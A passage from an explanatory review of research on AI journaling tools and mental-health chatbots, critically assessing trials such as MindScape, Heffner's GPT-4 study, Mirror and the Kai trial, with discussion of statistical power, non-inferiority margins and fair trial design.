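Over the first six weeks, positive affect rose by 7% (d = 0.39) and negative affect fell by 11% (d = 0.62). Scores on the PHQ-4, a four-question scale of depression and anxiety scored from 0 to 12, fell by a quarter of a point a week. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here than in the Ash study, because the researchers excluded students with high depression scores. But people often report fewer symptoms when they answer the same questions repeatedly, and the study had no comparison group to show how much the scores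 would have changed anyway.

The researchers also measured more than 20 outcomes and treated p-values as high as 0.10 as significant. At that threshold, about two outcomes would be expected to look significant even if the app did nothing. The students' ratings of their relationships with other people fell significantly, by 13% (p = 0.04). The abstract lists the improvements in mood and loneliness but not this decline. The weekly surveys showed no significant change in positive or negative affect, which is hard to reconcile with the gains between the first and last questionnaires.

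The two weeks with the open question can't serve as a comparison because they always came last, after the novelty had worn off, and the number of students answering the weekly survey dropped from about 15 to 6 and then 3. Entries were about 44 words long under both kinds of prompt. People usually write far more in 15 minutes of expressive writing, so even a large benefit would not show that AI had improved on expressive writing.

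Several other parts of the app could also have affected mood. Students did a one-minute breathing exercise before each entry. One student said the green light that showed the microphone was on made them think about whether they were using their phone the way they wanted to. Being tracked may change behaviour even if an AI doesn't write the prompts.

### Whether the prompts changed behaviour

Phone data can also show what people did after writing, without relying on their own reports. In *Not All Nudges Land*, Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026) matched each of 369 entries from MindScape's first six weeks to the behaviours it concerned, such as walking or texting. They compared each behaviour in the three days before the entry with the three days after, and counted it as improved if the average moved in the desired direction.

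Overall, 45.8% of cases improved. This is no better than chance, because someone whose walking varies at random would walk more in the second period about half the time. The best results were for incoming text messages (62.9% of 35 cases) and walking (58.0% of 50), but chance could easily produce differences from 50% this large. Some improvement would be likely even if the prompts had no effect, because an unusually inactive week tends to be followed by a more normal one.

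Mehjabin and colleagues emphasise that behaviours that depend on other people, such as conversations at places to eat and visits to fraternity or sorority houses, improved in only 15% to 22% of cases. They suggest that a prompt can't do much when other people have to cooperate. That may be true, but the scoring method is a simpler explanation. A student who visited no fraternity house in either period counts as "not improved", so any rare activity will score badly. Cycling (12.5%) and time at the gym (20.0%) scored just as low, though people can do both alone.

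The analysis also tested whether people did better after writing down an intention, and across all the entries they did not. For incoming texts, all eight entries with an intention preceded an improvement, compared with about half of the others (p = 0.028). But with 26 behaviours tested, one such result would not be surprising by chance, and the number of texts a person receives depends partly on other people. The researchers call these patterns exploratory and point out that well-being can improve over two months without a change in behaviour within three days.

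### Talking to a chatbot or writing alone

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared the two more directly in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They asked 334 American adults to discuss emotional topics with GPT-4, which they had instructed to be empathic and therapeutic, and 193 others to write about the same topics alone. After each topic, people rated how happy they felt at that moment from 0 to 100.

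People who had talked to the chatbot were happier on nine of the 12 topics. The overall difference was roughly d = 0.5, calculated from the published test statistic. The chatbot's advantage was largest for painful topics such as depression and hurt feelings. When the topics were ranked from most cheerful to most painful, the advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step, or about 16 points from one end to the other.

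The study randomly assigned topics, as its abstract says, but its methods section does not describe randomly assigning people to the chatbot or the journal, as a randomised trial would. Other details suggest that the researchers recruited the two groups separately. They reworded one topic for the chatbot group after finding the journal version awkward, and the groups filled in different questionnaires at the start. The chatbot group had an average age of 44.8 and was 43% women, while the journaling group had an average age of 37.2 and was 62% women. Random assignment would produce an age gap that large less than once in a million attempts, and the researchers excluded too few people afterwards to account for it.

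The groups may still have been comparable. People in the chatbot group wrote their first messages before seeing any reply, and those messages matched the journal entries in length and emotional tone. The chatbot's larger advantage on painful topics also remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and depression. These checks make it less likely that the chatbot group was more cheerful to begin with, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences.

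The larger problem is that the journaling group spent less time on each topic before rating their happiness. They wrote about 13 topics in a row, spending about a minute and an average of 12 words on each, while the chatbot group had three conversations of four to six minutes each. The total time was about the same. But someone who had just written one sentence about being deeply hurt had to rate their happiness while the memory was fresh. Someone in the chatbot group had several more minutes to recover, and might have felt better by then even if they had spent those minutes writing.

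An immediate rating also puts expressive writing at a disadvantage. Pennebaker and Beall's students felt worse after writing, and in Guo's analysis the benefits came later. Suppose the student who failed an exam writes honestly about it for 15 minutes and finishes close to tears, while a classmate chats with a friendly bot and finishes in a better mood. The bot would get the better rating at that moment, but a month later the student who wrote may be the one who has come to terms with failing. Heffner and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether the effects last.

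The study does offer a plausible account of how the conversations lifted people's mood. Another copy of GPT-4 scored the tone of every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot echoed each person's tone but stayed more positive, and on painful topics people's messages gradually became more positive as well. The researchers modelled happiness after a conversation as

happiness ~ b₁ × e₁ + b₂ × e₂ + b₃ × e₃,

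where e₁ is how far the tone of the first message was above neutral, e₂ is how far the middle messages were on average above the first, and e₃ is the same for the last message. The b's are weights estimated from the data, and the first message had the largest (2.20, compared with 0.55 and 0.97). So a person who began gloomily but ended on a brighter note tended to report more happiness than someone who stayed gloomy. The model also predicted happiness in the journaling group fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47.

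Writing more cheerfully may make people happier, but people who already feel better also write more cheerfully, and the model can't separate the two effects. Heffner and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that keeps steering people towards the positive might distract them from deeper work on a problem. If so, the positivity that gave the chatbot an advantage after five minutes could be a drawback over several weeks.

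### Questions or ready-made sentences

An AI tool can reply to journal entries, which turns the journal into a conversation, or it can just help with the writing. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to write either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for, and to get one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes. One version of the tool showed a question beside the text after 20 seconds without typing. The other suggested how to continue the sentence after a one-second pause, and the writer could press a key to accept. For example, it suggested "thank you for always being there for me" to someone who had begun a letter to their father.

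The analysis covered 401 people. Affect balance, which is positive feelings minus negative ones on a scale from −24 to 24, rose by about one point among people who got suggested sentences and did not rise among those who got questions. The difference was significant (p = 0.007) and would narrowly remain so after a Bonferroni correction for the six measures of well-being. The suggested-sentences group also had an advantage in positive feelings alone (p = 0.037), but this would not be significant after the correction. Life satisfaction and feelings of gratitude rose by similar amounts in both groups.

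Both positive and negative feelings increased. The increase in negative feelings may be real, since thinking about loved ones can be sad. It may also have arisen partly because the researchers had to convert different sets of answer labels to a common scale.

People who were offered suggested sentences claimed less of the text as their own than those who got questions, when both groups used a slider to show how far it belonged to them or to the AI. A separate questionnaire on ownership showed no difference, perhaps because even the people offered sentences wrote most of the text themselves. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt less ownership (a correlation of −0.43) and liked the program better, but their well-being did not improve more. People chose how many suggestions to accept, so it's also possible that those who cared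 less about the task accepted more.

In their comments, 12% of the people who got questions said that the program made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got suggested sentences. People who got sentences were more likely to say that the help interrupted their train of thought (13% against 6%), though one person who accepted few of the sentences still found them useful because they "spurred my thought process". Some people in the question group barely noticed the questions, and 16% of the group said that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, so part of the group wrote with little or no AI.

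Bui and colleagues argue that designers should decide which parts of the exercise need to stay effortful, rather than simply making writing as easy as possible. This is sensible, but their experiment can't show which parts those are, because it measured how people felt just after a single session. If effort helps by giving people a clearer understanding of their lives, the benefit might take weeks to appear.

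The experiment also cannot show that AI helped, because no group wrote without it, as the researchers acknowledge. An earlier study they cite, by Watkins and colleagues (2003), found that just thinking about a person one is grateful to immediately increased positive feelings. A group that wrote without AI might therefore have benefited as much as either AI group, or more.

### A larger trial of a journaling app

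Mirror is a journaling app for teenagers and young adults from the Child Mind Institute, an American non-profit. Users write, speak or film their entries and record their mood. According to the institute's *Mirror* page, clinicians wrote the prompts. After the user finishes an entry, AI looks for patterns and writes a summary. The institute's *How Mirror Uses AI to Help Teens Understand Emotions* presents this as a starting point for further reflection. The software also checks entries for signs of self-harm, and if it finds strong ones, it shows links to sources of help instead of a summary.

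The Child Mind Institute tested its app in an eight-week randomised trial with 507 young adults who had mild to moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The trial's registration, *Mirror Journaling App Study*, describes four groups. One journaled with structured prompts and regular feedback, another journaled freely, and both also tracked their mood in the app. The third group only tracked their mood, and the fourth received information about mental health services. Participants knew what they had been given.

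*Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale* (Milham, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that journaling reduced anxiety slightly more than the control conditions did, with d between 0.16 and 0.19 at eight weeks and a month later. The effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If GAD-7 scores in such a group have a standard deviation of about 4 or 5, the difference is less than one point, which few people would notice.

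The researchers also report a 90% to 97% probability, from a Bayesian analysis, that journaling reduced anxiety by any amount. This is some evidence of a benefit, but not of a large one. They describe the benefit as specific to anxiety, which earlier research gives little reason to expect. The review *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* found that depression and trauma symptoms improved more consistently than anxiety did.

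The trial was too small to reliably detect effects of this size. With about 127 people in each group, it had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.35 standard deviations. Even comparing everyone who journaled with everyone who didn't would detect a true effect of 0.17 standard deviations only about half the time.

None of the planned comparisons isolates the effect of the AI. Only the guided journaling group got prompts, but people had written them, and that group also got more feedback. A clear advantage for guided journaling would therefore have been evidence for the combination of prompts and extra feedback. To test the AI summaries, the trial would have needed two groups with the same prompts, only one of which saw a summary.

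### A fairer trial

A better trial would have everyone use the same app, write on the same topics for the same length of time and get the same reminders. Only the help shown on the page would differ between groups.

| Group | What the student sees | What it adds to the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain writing | "Write about something that has been difficult this week." | – |
| Fixed prompts | The same topic, then "What has been the hardest part?" | A question that people wrote in advance |
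| AI prompts | The same topic, then "On Monday you were dreading telling your parents. What happened?" | A question based on the student's own entries |

If the second group did better than the first, questions would be useful, and an app could supply them from a list. The trial would show that a language model was worth adding only if the third group did better than the second. For a stricter comparison, the researchers could give the second group questions that the AI had written for other people instead of fixed prompts. Both groups would then get equally well-written questions, and only the fit with the person would differ. The researchers would need to leave out questions that were obviously about someone else.

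The three versions would also have to match in details that seem unimportant. If the AI prompts use phone data, the app should collect the same data from everyone, since people may behave differently when they know an app is tracking them. Any breathing exercise should be in all three versions or in none. The app should also record how long and how much people write, because AI prompts might work simply by getting people to write for longer. That would still be a benefit, but a longer timer might achieve it more simply.

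The number of people needed depends on how much AI could plausibly add. The whole benefit of expressive writing averages about 0.15 in Frattaroli's analysis, so an AI prompt that added another 0.15 would double it. With the formula for 80% power introduced earlier,

n = 15.7 / 0.15² ≈ 698.

That is about 700 people in each group, or 2,100 in all, compared with 20 in total in MindScape. Testing both steps in the table, with a Bonferroni correction for the two comparisons, would raise the number to about 850 per group. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce it, from 700 to about 450 per group if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.6.

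The timing of the measurements matters as much as the number of participants. Researchers could ask for a mood rating after every entry, but the main outcome should be a standard scale of depression or well-being about three months after the writing starts, with another measurement at six months. If the AI group feels better than the others after each entry but is no better off at three months, the prompts will have made journaling more pleasant but not more effective. A good question might instead lead a student to write about something they had been avoiding, and they might feel worse that evening but better by the end of term.

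## Chatbots compared with human care

The claim that a chatbot rivals human care can mean three things, and each needs a different comparison group. The chatbot may be as good as a clinician treating the same people. It may be better than the care people actually get, which for many is a referral they never follow up. Or it may be useful alongside a clinician, for example by helping someone practise between appointments. For the student who failed an exam, the chatbot would replace a weekly counsellor in the first case, a six-week wait for the counselling centre in the second, and nothing in the third.

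### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A superiority trial tests whether one treatment is better than another. Finding no significant difference, as in the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT, doesn't establish that the two are equally good. To show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers need a non-inferiority trial. They first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept in return for the chatbot's lower cost or easier access. The chatbot passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin.

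Suppose the margin is 1 point on the GAD-7 and scores have a standard deviation of 4.5. If the chatbot and the therapist are in fact equally effective, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = 15.7 × (4.5 / 1)² ≈ 318

people per group, or 636 in all. This is the earlier formula for sample size with the margin in place of the expected benefit. If the chatbot is really half a point worse, it is still within the margin, but the room for error halves and the number needed quadruples to about 1,270 per group.

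The table gives three invented results for such a trial.

| People per group | How much worse the chatbot did, in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Within the 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | No | Not established |
| 318 | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | Yes, the therapist did better | Yes |

With 20 people per group, the averages are identical, but the chatbot could still be nearly 3 points worse. The therapist is clearly better when each group has 1,000 people, though the difference is smaller than the largest one the researchers had agreed to accept.

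A wide non-inferiority margin makes the test too easy. If therapy lowers anxiety by 2 points more than no treatment, a chatbot that does nothing could pass with a margin of 2 points. The therapy also has to work in the trial itself, because a useless chatbot can match therapists whose patients don't improve. Missed sessions and careless measurement tend to make the two groups look alike, which makes a superiority trial harder to pass and a non-inferiority trial easier.

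Some claims of non-inferiority have much weaker support than this. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group in reducing depression. But the review found no effect size or significance testing for that trial. Without a confidence interval and a non-inferiority margin, "noninferior" means only that the groups' averages looked similar.

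### A nurse hotline in Hong Kong

Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety*, recruited 124 parents through the heads of kindergartens and primary schools between October 2022 and March 2023. They randomly assigned half to a chatbot and half to a nurse-staffed telephone line. The chatbot used a language model for some of its answers, and its data covered COVID-19 vaccination, government rules and health care procedures, so it was closer to an information service than to therapy. Parents filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before the conversation and again afterwards, usually straight away.

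All 62 parents in the chatbot group completed both rounds, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did, and the analysis left out the other 21. In the chatbot group, anxiety fell from 4.7 to 3.4 and depression from 5.1 to 3.7. In the hotline group, anxiety went from 4.4 to 4.1 and depression from 5.5 to 4.8. The changes were significant only in the chatbot group, but the difference between the two groups was not significant for either measure (p = 0.19 for anxiety and 0.38 for depression).

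The paper concludes from this that the chatbot was "comparable" to the nurses and that it showed potential compared with them. The second conclusion relies on a common mistake. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another does not show a significant difference between them, especially when the second group is a third smaller.

After adjustment for starting scores, the chatbot group finished 0.8 points lower on the GAD-7 than the hotline group. The confidence interval, calculated here from the published standard error, runs from about 2.1 points lower to 0.4 higher. That would have met a 1-point margin for showing that the chatbot was no worse than the hotline, if the researchers had set one. But the hotline group's anxiety fell by only 0.3 points, so there was hardly any benefit for the chatbot to match. Most of the parents had few symptoms at the start, and the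 second questionnaire came too soon to show much change. The trial is a pilot, and Chen and colleagues call for larger ones.

### The Kai trial

The largest comparison so far of a chatbot with therapists comes from Israel and tested Kai, a chatbot from Kai.ai that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 university students who reported psychological distress to Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328) for 12 weeks. They measured the students again three months after the 12 weeks ended.

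A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives much more detail and reports on 977 students. It doesn't mention the 995, but the groups, period and results match so closely that it almost certainly describes the same trial. To enter, students had to score at least 3 on the anxiety or depression half of the PHQ-4. The researchers excluded anyone who was suicidal, psychotic, in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Average scores at the start were in the mild range (7.4 on the GAD-7 and 7.9 on the PHQ-9).

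Each therapy group had about 20 students and met once a week for 90 minutes with a licensed clinical psychologist. The sessions drew on CBT, mindfulness and several other methods, most of which Kai also used. The team asked students in the Kai group to use it at least three times a week.

The table shows how much better the Kai group did than each of the other groups, with 95% confidence intervals. Both figures comparing depression in the Kai and group therapy groups are from the paper on 977 students. The other follow-up figures are from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

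| Outcome | Against group therapy, 12 weeks | Against waiting list, 12 weeks | Against group therapy, 3 months later | Against waiting list, 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.17 lower (1.67 to 2.67) | 2.15 lower (1.65 to 2.65) | 1.65 lower (0.87 to 2.42) | 2.08 lower (1.30 to 2.85) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.65 lower (0.01 to 1.30) | 1.99 lower (1.35 to 2.63) | 0.86 lower (−0.18 to 1.90) | 1.79 lower (0.76 to 2.82) |
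| Well-being (WHO-5, 0–100) | 5.72 higher (2.71 to 8.73) | 9.16 higher (6.14 to 12.18) | 6.08 higher (3.07 to 9.10) | 10.13 higher (7.11 to 13.15) |
| Life satisfaction | 1.19 higher (0.23 to 2.14) | 2.58 higher (1.62 to 3.54) | 2.17 higher (1.05 to 3.29) | 2.79 higher (1.67 to 3.91) |
| Post-traumatic stress | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

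Kai's advantage over group therapy in depression at 12 weeks was not significant after correction for multiple tests. About 35% of each group did not answer the follow-up survey, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, so the figures in the last two columns are less certain than they look. ReachMD reports that there were no serious adverse events, but that distress briefly rose in four students using Kai and five in group therapy.

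### Group therapy that didn't reduce anxiety

The two anxiety figures at 12 weeks, 2.17 and 2.15, are almost identical. If Kai beat group therapy and the waiting list by the same amount, then 12 weeks with a psychologist did no more for anxiety than waiting did. The table gives the average scores from the paper on 977 students. Each cell lists the score at the start, at 12 weeks and three months later.

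| Outcome | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 7.2 → 6.3 → 6.2 | 7.5 → 8.7 → 8.5 | 7.5 → 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Depression | 7.6 → 6.7 → 6.5 | 8.2 → 7.9 → 8.0 | 7.9 → 8.9 → 8.8 |
| Well-being | 54.9 → 61.4 → 61.0 | 52.4 → 53.1 → 53.0 | 53.0 → 50.4 → 49.3 |
| Life satisfaction | 28.0 → 29.0 → 28.7 | 27.8 → 27.8 → 26.7 | 27.8 → 26.3 → 26.1 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 4.3 → 3.5 → 3.4 | 4.4 → 3.8 → 3.7 | 4.6 → 4.0 → 4.0 |

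Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from students in those groups getting worse. This is unusual. In the Therabot trial, for example, the waiting group improved. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, told HCPLive in *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that the trial took place during prolonged stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. Disappointment at having to wait could explain the rise on the waiting list, but not the same rise among students in therapy.

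The figures for students with more serious anxiety are even stranger. Among those who started at 10 or above on the GAD-7, 52 of 92 in the Kai group had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 (7%) on the waiting list. Regression to the mean alone would normally bring more than 7% of a waiting group below the cut-off. In the same waiting group, 25 of the 46 students who started above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress had dropped below it. A stressful few months might have kept anxiety high without affecting post-traumatic stress scores, but the paper doesn't examine this.

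Poor attendance can't explain why the therapy failed, since students went to 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average. They also spent nearly as much time in therapy as the Kai group spent with the chatbot, about 77 minutes a week compared with an estimated 82. But in a 90-minute session with 20 students, an equal share of the speaking time would be four and a half minutes each, even if the psychologist never spoke. A student using Kai didn't have to share it, used it three days a week on average, and could open it during a bad night. Supervisors found that the psychologists had delivered more than 90% of the planned content, so the format may have been more to blame than the staff.

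The trial is therefore good evidence that Kai reduced anxiety more than these large groups did, but not that it reduces anxiety as well as effective therapy does. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, points out that group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Few readers would suspect this from HCPLive's headline, which describes the chatbot as matching group therapy. Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being better than therapy, and suggested that constant availability may matter a great deal for anxiety.

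The evidence for Kai is stronger on depression. Here group therapy did beat the waiting list, by 1.25 points (0.61 to 1.90), although most of that gap arose because the waiting group got worse. Kai did at least as well as group therapy, and even at follow-up the interval allows for Kai being at most about 0.2 points worse. By that standard, Kai matched a human treatment that had a small effect.

In The Washington Times (2026), Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, doubted that students felt less anxious or depressed. The Kai group's average fall of 0.9 points is indeed too small for most people to notice. The difference of about 2 points between groups is within the range that patients notice, but part of that difference is a worsening that the Kai group avoided, which students would not feel.

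Kai's effect on anxiety was about 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 among those with low loneliness. Students in the Kai group also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, according to Dolan. That is a success if they no longer needed therapy, but some may have settled for a chatbot when they needed more. The women who used Mindsurf in Mexico went to therapists more often than those on the waiting list, so apps don't always make people less likely to seek therapy.

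### What Kai is and who tested it

Kai is only partly generative. Shoshani and colleagues describe several connected components, including ones that detect emotion, identify what the user wants, generate open conversation and run structured exercises. Fine-tuning, prompts and passages from a library of therapeutic material guide the replies. Kai also sends morning and evening check-ins, plays videos, keeps a journal of the user's conversations and remembers past ones. Licensed clinicians review messages that the software flags as risky and can contact the user. The paper doesn't report how many replies a language model composed, or which model it was, so the result can be credited to the supervised service as a whole but not to generative AI in particular.

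Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai and a professor at Reichman University, which ran the trial. An assistant with no ties to the company carried out the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. The students rated their own symptoms, knowing which group they were in.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), is dated 12 May 2025 and gives 10 May as the first day of enrolment, but according to the papers, the trial started in early April. If the papers are right, the plan became public about a month after the trial began, though well before any student had reached week 12. The registration also lists substance use as a primary outcome, with a prediction that Kai would reduce it. The main paper's abstract lists the other five primary outcomes but omits substance use,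 and the second paper doesn't report it either.

The same registration describes a planned second experiment comparing Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service. That would be a much closer test of whether Kai is as good as a clinician, because students in the comparison group would each see a counsellor one-on-one.

### Therapists in Ukraine and a voice coach in Chicago

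*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) reports a Ukrainian trial of 104 women with diagnosed anxiety disorders who were living in active war zones. Liana Spytska of Kyiv International University compared a chatbot called Friend with traditional psychotherapy. Spytska concluded that therapy reduced anxiety more, and recommended the chatbot for places where people can't see a therapist.

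This doesn't contradict the Kai trial. The women in Ukraine had diagnosed disorders, while most of the Israeli students had mild symptoms, and the Israeli therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. The chatbots may have differed just as much. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian chatbot called Friend that gives psychological first aid through Telegram and has reached more than 100,000 people. It is a decision tree with no AI. Spytska's paper calls its Friend "AI-powered", so the two may be different programs, but if they are the same, the therapists did better than a scripted chatbot, not an AI one.

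Lumen, a rule-based voice coach, has a better trial design than either. It talks users through problem-solving treatment, in which a person picks one problem, lists possible solutions, tries one and reviews how it went. In the pilot trial, *Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress*, 42 adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety used Lumen and 21 were on a waiting list. Over 16 weeks, the Lumen group improved more on depression (d = 0.49) and anxiety (d = 0.51). The other main outcome was brain activity. The pilot did not compare Lumen with a human coach.

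The larger trial compares Lumen with a human coach. According to Veeva's *Study of a PST Trained Voice Enabled Artificial Intelligence Counselor*, a copy of the trial's registration, about 100 people get Lumen, 50 get the same treatment from a human coach and 50 go on a waiting list, with final measurements after 18 weeks. Because both coaches deliver the same therapy, any difference in results between them should come from the coach. The waiting list also lets the researchers check that human coaching works, a check that group therapy failed in the Kai trial.

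But the trial is small for showing that Lumen is as good as a person. With groups of 100 and 50, the standard error of d is about

√(1/100 + 1/50) ≈ 0.17,

and an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test requires a margin about 2.8 times as large, or 0.49. That is as big as Lumen's entire benefit over waiting in the pilot. A coach with no effect at all could fall within such a margin.

### The care people actually get

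A chatbot could be less effective than a good therapist and still be better than the care most people receive. At many universities, students are only given the name of a counselling centre. *Population-Based RCT of a Digital Cognitive-Behavioural Guided Self-Help Intervention* (2026) compared a guided online CBT course with a referral to whatever care the student's college provided. The researchers assessed 39,194 students at 26 American colleges and randomly assigned 6,205 who had, or were at high risk of, anxiety, depression or an eating disorder to one of the two.

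Fewer students in the digital group than in the referral group had a mental disorder at six weeks, six months and two years. The digital group also had less anxiety and depression on average. Uptake of services was 74.4% in the digital group and 30.2% in the referral group.

That gap in uptake could produce most of the benefit, even if the college's counsellors were better than the course. Suppose counselling lowers a student's PHQ-9 score by 6 points and the online course lowers it by only 3. Across everyone offered each one, the average benefit is

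counselling: 0.302 × 6 ≈ 1.8 points
online course: 0.744 × 3 ≈ 2.2 points.

The weaker treatment does more good overall because more people use it. A dean deciding what to offer 6,000 students should care about the average benefit across all of them. But in this example, a student who is willing and able to see a counsellor would benefit more from doing so.

The programme was a guided course, not a chatbot, so its success doesn't show that chatbots would work, but researchers could use the same design to test one. They could offer a generative chatbot to half the students who screen positive, refer the rest as usual, and then measure everyone, including those who never opened the chatbot or rang the counselling centre.

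Chatbot makers often suggest their products for people waiting for therapy. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested Wysa for this purpose with patients referred to the public talking-therapy service in part of London. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomised 76, assigning two to Wysa for every one in the control group. They lost contact with 30 of the 76. Over 12 weeks, the mean change in depression was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

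With 46 people left and scores that varied a great deal, the true difference could be about 3 points in either direction, so this result is not clear evidence of failure. The recruitment figures may be more informative. Only about one in six of the invited patients agreed to take part, and some who used Wysa said its conversational limitations put them off. Patients who want a therapist may not want a chatbot in the meantime.

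### A chatbot alongside a therapist

CBT depends on the exercises people do between sessions, and many people don't do them. A chatbot that helps with these exercises could make therapy more effective without replacing therapists. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues tried this in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, with 19 Romanian students who had moderate symptoms but no diagnosed disorder. The students attended four weekly group sessions and could use a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The chatbot's prompts followed the same therapy as the group sessions.

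Seventeen students finished. Their GAD-7 scores fell by 3 points on average and their well-being improved, but the changes in depression and social anxiety were not significant. The published p-values for the two improvements match one-tailed tests, which are more lenient than two-tailed ones. Students rated the chatbot's usability highly, at 85 out of 100. They were active on it on a median of 23 days but sent a median of only 15 messages over the month, so on many of those days they can't have written anything.

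All of the students had both the groups and the chatbot, so the study can't separate the effects of the groups, the chatbot and ordinary recovery. Tulbure and colleagues call it a feasibility study and want a randomised trial next. In that trial, everyone should attend the groups and half should also get the chatbot. A stricter version would give the other half a workbook with the same exercises, to test whether the conversation adds anything to the exercises.

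In a larger study of a similar approach, a team led by Habicht (2025), from the company Limbic, followed NHS patients in human-led group therapy who used an AI support tool. The team concluded that the combination was a promising way to improve results and attendance. However, Limbic makes such tools, and patients who choose to use one may be more committed to therapy from the start, as with frequent users of Wysa.

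### Rating the session instead of the patient

Raters can also compare a chatbot with a therapist by scoring their sessions. Supervisors already do this for trainees, scoring whether they set an agenda, ask useful questions and carry an exercise through. Rating a chatbot's transcripts costs far less than a trial and can reveal specific faults, such as the generic advice that therapists noticed when they read chatbots' replies. Raters should not know whether a session came from a chatbot or a therapist. This is often possible with text, because people struggled to tell a machine's therapeutic replies from a human's in research cited by Tulbure and colleagues.

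A good session doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. In the Kai trial, 91% of the students in group therapy called the sessions helpful, but their anxiety rose as much as it did on the waiting list. Students rated Kai about as warm and competent as other students rated the human therapists, but the students weren't trained raters, and each group judged only the help it had received. High ratings from clinicians would be better evidence that a chatbot delivers CBT properly, but it would still take a trial to show that the CBT helps.

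### What a fair comparison must match

Researchers comparing a chatbot with human care have to decide which differences to remove. Giving both groups the same hours takes away the chatbot's main advantage, which is that it is available at any time. If the hours differ, the chatbot may do better only because people spend more time with it. The right choice depends on which claim the researchers want to test.

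| | To test whether a chatbot is as good as a clinician | To test whether it is better than existing care |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | People whom a clinician would normally treat | Everyone to whom the service would offer the chatbot |
| Hours | The same total time for each person | Whatever each option provides in practice |
| Therapist quality | Trained therapists using a method and format known to work for the problem | The service's usual staff |
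| Attendance | Similar in both groups, with reasons for missed sessions | Natural uptake, counting people who never start |
| Cost | Recorded for both | The same budget, including staff who monitor the chatbot |
| Access | Both start at once | Normal queues, travel and opening hours |

In a trial of a chatbot used alongside a therapist, both groups need the same therapist and the same number of sessions. If possible, the therapists should also not know which patients have the chatbot, because they might give more attention to those who seem to be missing out.

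Severity is the hardest of these to get right. Most chatbot trials exclude people who are suicidal, psychotic or already in treatment, which protects participants but leaves out many of the people clinicians treat. Students with a GAD-7 score of 7 have little anxiety to reduce, so a chatbot can more easily match a therapist's results with them.

The clinician time a chatbot requires can also change how it compares with human care. Kai's clinicians read flagged messages in real time, which is a sensible precaution but takes staff time. If a chatbot needs one clinician for every few hundred users, the proper comparison may be with whatever else that clinician could do in the same hours, such as running smaller therapy groups.

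## Non-use, dropout and missing data

People in a trial can stop using the tool or stop answering the researchers' questionnaires. The student who failed an exam might delete the chatbot after four days but still fill in the questionnaire eight weeks later. The researchers then know how the student is doing and can include them in the analysis. If the student instead talks to the chatbot every night but ignores the researchers' emails, the researchers don't learn whether the chatbot helped.

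Papers often use "attrition" or "dropout" both for people who stop using a tool and for people who don't complete the questionnaires. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied people who had signed up for Clare, a generative chatbot that users can text or talk to by phone. Of 348 active users, 53 were left in the analysis after four weeks and 21 after eight, which the paper calls 94% attrition. But to stay in the analysis, people had to keep using Clare and complete the questionnaires. Someone who texted Clare daily but skipped a survey counted as lost, so the 94% doesn't show how many people had stopped using Clare.

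### How quickly use declines

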